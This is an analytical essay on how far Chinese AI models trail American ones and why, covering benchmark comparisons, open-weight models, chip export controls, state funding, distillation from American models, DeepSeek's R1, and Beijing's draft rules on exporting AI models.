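Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

In percentage terms, the gap between American and Chinese AI looks almost closed. Stanford University's AI Index found the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

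Such percentages are hard to convert into time, because models released many months apart can get almost the same score on an easy test. In CAISI's trials, V4 scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's own selection of tests had put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it committed to its tests before it had the results, so its estimate is probably more reliable.

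Chinese models came closest to American ones in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its performance also varied by task. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

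China's position is stronger in open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.AI, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. According to Epoch AI, the world's best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese models specifically. V4 was also cheaper than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, though it cost up to 41% more on the other two.

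Chips are the main limit on further progress. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Developers had used such centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them. In one reported case, another company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the gap with competitors could reach nine months.

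### State money and state universities

The State Council set its AI goals five years before ChatGPT appeared, and public support is large, at 10 to 15 billion dollars a year by the French Treasury's estimate. In early 2025 Beijing added a national fund of 8.2 billion dollars for AI alone, according to Pajot. The state also helps companies that never receive a grant. Public universities train their researchers, and some companies started there, including Z.AI, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. Local governments built data centres, and some centres with Chinese processors get cheap electricity.

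The state has also pushed companies to use AI. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The documents show that Beijing encourages distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, because small distilled models are cheap enough for factories to run. Getting companies to use AI was also a priority in the 2017 plan and AI Plus, and here state direction seems to have had a real effect.

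State direction is a less convincing explanation for the quality of the leading models. The chip industry has had a large state fund since before the 2017 plan, and it has national champions in SMIC and Huawei. Yet China is further behind in chips than in models, which have been developed mostly by private companies. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because making advanced chips requires foreign machines that Washington restricts, while a developer that already has computing power doesn't need such machines to build a model. Still, if state money and national champions were enough, we would expect China to be further behind in models than in chips.

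### Private companies

Chinese companies were making progress in AI before the state had a strategy for it. In its 2017 plan, the state already claimed a world lead in voice and image recognition, which the plan can't have caused. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were also large by then. The state had shielded them from much foreign competition but let them decide what to build.

Since then, the lead among Chinese developers has changed hands quickly. DeepSeek had the most talked-about Chinese model in early 2025. Z.AI reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (programming that a model carries out over many steps) with GLM-5.2, and Moonshot followed within weeks. Alibaba previewed a rival, Qwen3.8-Max, the same month. The government would have no obvious reason to want this competition if it had chosen a winner in advance.

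Private investors have paid for part of China's progress in AI. Z.AI listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. A company with so little revenue depends on investors' expectations, and official support for AI may be one reason those expectations are so high. Even this private funding may therefore depend partly on the state.

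The engineering is easier to credit to the companies. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to get as much performance as they can, while Chinese ones accept slightly less performance in order to use much less computing. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is a rough measure of its size. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. American export controls probably encouraged Chinese laboratories to use less computing. If so, Washington as well as Beijing had some influence on the direction of Chinese research.

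### American models as teachers

Distillation works because a strong model's answers contain some of its skill. The developer asks a stronger "teacher" model difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using the output of OpenAI models to improve an Alibaba model. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems step by step, and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba's own researchers published a more systematic method in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored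 and refined it before training smaller models on it.

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had already responded to this complaint in private, at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. Distillation is indeed common elsewhere and is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so distilling their models for that purpose can break a contract.

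The same US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these sources are anonymous and have an interest in how much credit distillation gets.

Z.AI's recent delays are better evidence that distillation mattered. The company had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to one person cited by The Business Times. But Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month, and Kimi K3 beat its American rivals at one kind of coding, which would be hard to do by imitation alone. Distillation also needs computing power and can't transfer everything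 a strong model can do. It seems to have helped Chinese companies follow closely, but it explains much less about where they have been ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work.

### DeepSeek, a champion after the fact

DeepSeek is a useful test because all three explanations apply to it. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in 2023 as a subsidiary of the fund. High-Flyer's money allowed DeepSeek to concentrate on research before it had to make a profit. The company had 143 employees when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. In his March 2025 memo, Pajot described its ties to the Chinese authorities as unclear.

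R1 was the best open-weight model of its day and a direct competitor to o1. Much of its computing efficiency came from a design that divides the model into many "expert" parts and uses only some at a time. American investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or $600 billion. Pajot thought the more lasting effect was on the industry's business model. American companies had assumed that better AI required ever larger models and more chips, and R1 gave customers and investors a reason to doubt that.

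He still thought chips mattered, however, because cheaper AI could lead people to use so much more of it that total demand for computing would rise. Moonshot expects slower releases if it loses its overseas computing, which suggests that he was right to be cautious.

The stated cost of R1 was also doubtful. DeepSeek cited 6 million dollars for training, which left out its data centres, salaries and earlier research. A specialist firm claimed that the company had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States did not allow it to buy, and that its equipment would have cost about 1.6 billion dollars. Pajot found the larger figure more plausible. But both could be roughly true, because the smaller figure is the extra cost of training one model and the larger is the investment needed to train models at all. The larger figure is the relevant one for judging whether a small company without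 rich backers could have done the same.

Which chips DeepSeek used matters for judging the export controls. If it used only the weaker H800, as it said, its engineers found a way round the restrictions. If it had H100s, it got them through smuggling or earlier purchases. Pajot concluded that the controls' effectiveness looked doubtful either way, though he added that they might have kept R1 from being better.

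The order of events matters more for judging the state's role. Pajot suggests that DeepSeek's success "may have come as a pleasant surprise for Beijing", which then promoted the company as a national champion. Major Chinese platforms, including WeChat, Baidu and Huawei's cloud service, added its model, and about a dozen vehicle manufacturers and several large ports formed partnerships with it. The $8.2 billion AI fund can't explain R1, because the first press report Pajot cites on the fund appeared the day the model was released.

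China SatNet had official favour years before it had working satellites. DeepSeek is closer to the quantum laboratory in Hefei, because both were doing well before Beijing singled them out. But the laboratory belonged to a public university, whereas a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek.

Pajot's suggestion is cautious and doesn't rule out earlier, undisclosed help. He also describes the Chinese approach as a mix of state guidance, private ingenuity and open-source collaboration. For R1, though, there is specific evidence of private money and engineering but only thin evidence of state guidance before January 2025.

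### Party control and the draft export rules

The Party can control a company it did not create. R1's answers about Tiananmen, Taiwan and the Uyghurs followed the official line, and a 2017 intelligence law lets the authorities demand access to the data that Chinese companies hold. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security. He also worried about deepfakes that spread political rumours.

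In 2026 Beijing began considering controls on the export of AI models. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies subject to export bans or licences. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), 23 of the 40 additions are AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it opened.

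The outright bans are fairly narrow. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that they cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. They also cover agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Some chip design technology is on the list too.

The larger change concerns open-weight models. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, explains that the draft applies to the parameters and source code of large models above a performance threshold, which the ministries left to be set in the final version. Bloomberg reported that the threshold would be two trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten best models in tests of performance and safety. GLM-5.5 would exceed the size limit, and a new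 model as good as Kimi K3 could be covered because of its rank, even if it were small. The rule would therefore apply to the models behind China's lead in open-weight AI.

The ministries also left companies several ways to keep selling. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which keep the parameters on the developer's computers. Export licensing would be simpler for open-source technology. Technology that is already public would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rules were a response to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and were not aimed at any country.

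These exemptions suggest that Beijing wants its companies to keep growing abroad while it gains a veto over their most valuable technology. A veto gives Beijing strong control over models that already exist, but it does little to explain why Chinese companies were able to build them.

### Which parts of the state-led picture fit AI

State direction explains the conditions around Chinese AI better than it explains the work inside the laboratories. The state protected the home market, trains researchers, subsidises the use of Chinese chips and presses the rest of the economy to adopt AI. It can also stop the release of a model. The dependence on foreign equipment that Julienne described in quantum research is at least as serious in AI, where a change in American licensing can delay a model by months.

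DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI competed for the lead, and in July the authorities had to talk to private companies about models those companies had developed. This does not fit the idea that the state chose a champion in advance, or that a chain of command ran from a national plan to a laboratory and then to a company, as it partly did in quantum technology. Hidden spending could change this judgement, since the published figures for AI do not show which companies received public money or when.

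State direction may also become more important. Private laboratories could work around the chip shortage as long as they could rent Nvidia processors abroad and learn from American models, but both have become harder since the autumn of 2026. If both remain this hard, the laboratories will need more processors from Huawei and SMIC and more time on the national computing network, and their progress will depend much more on whether China's industrial policy for chips works.
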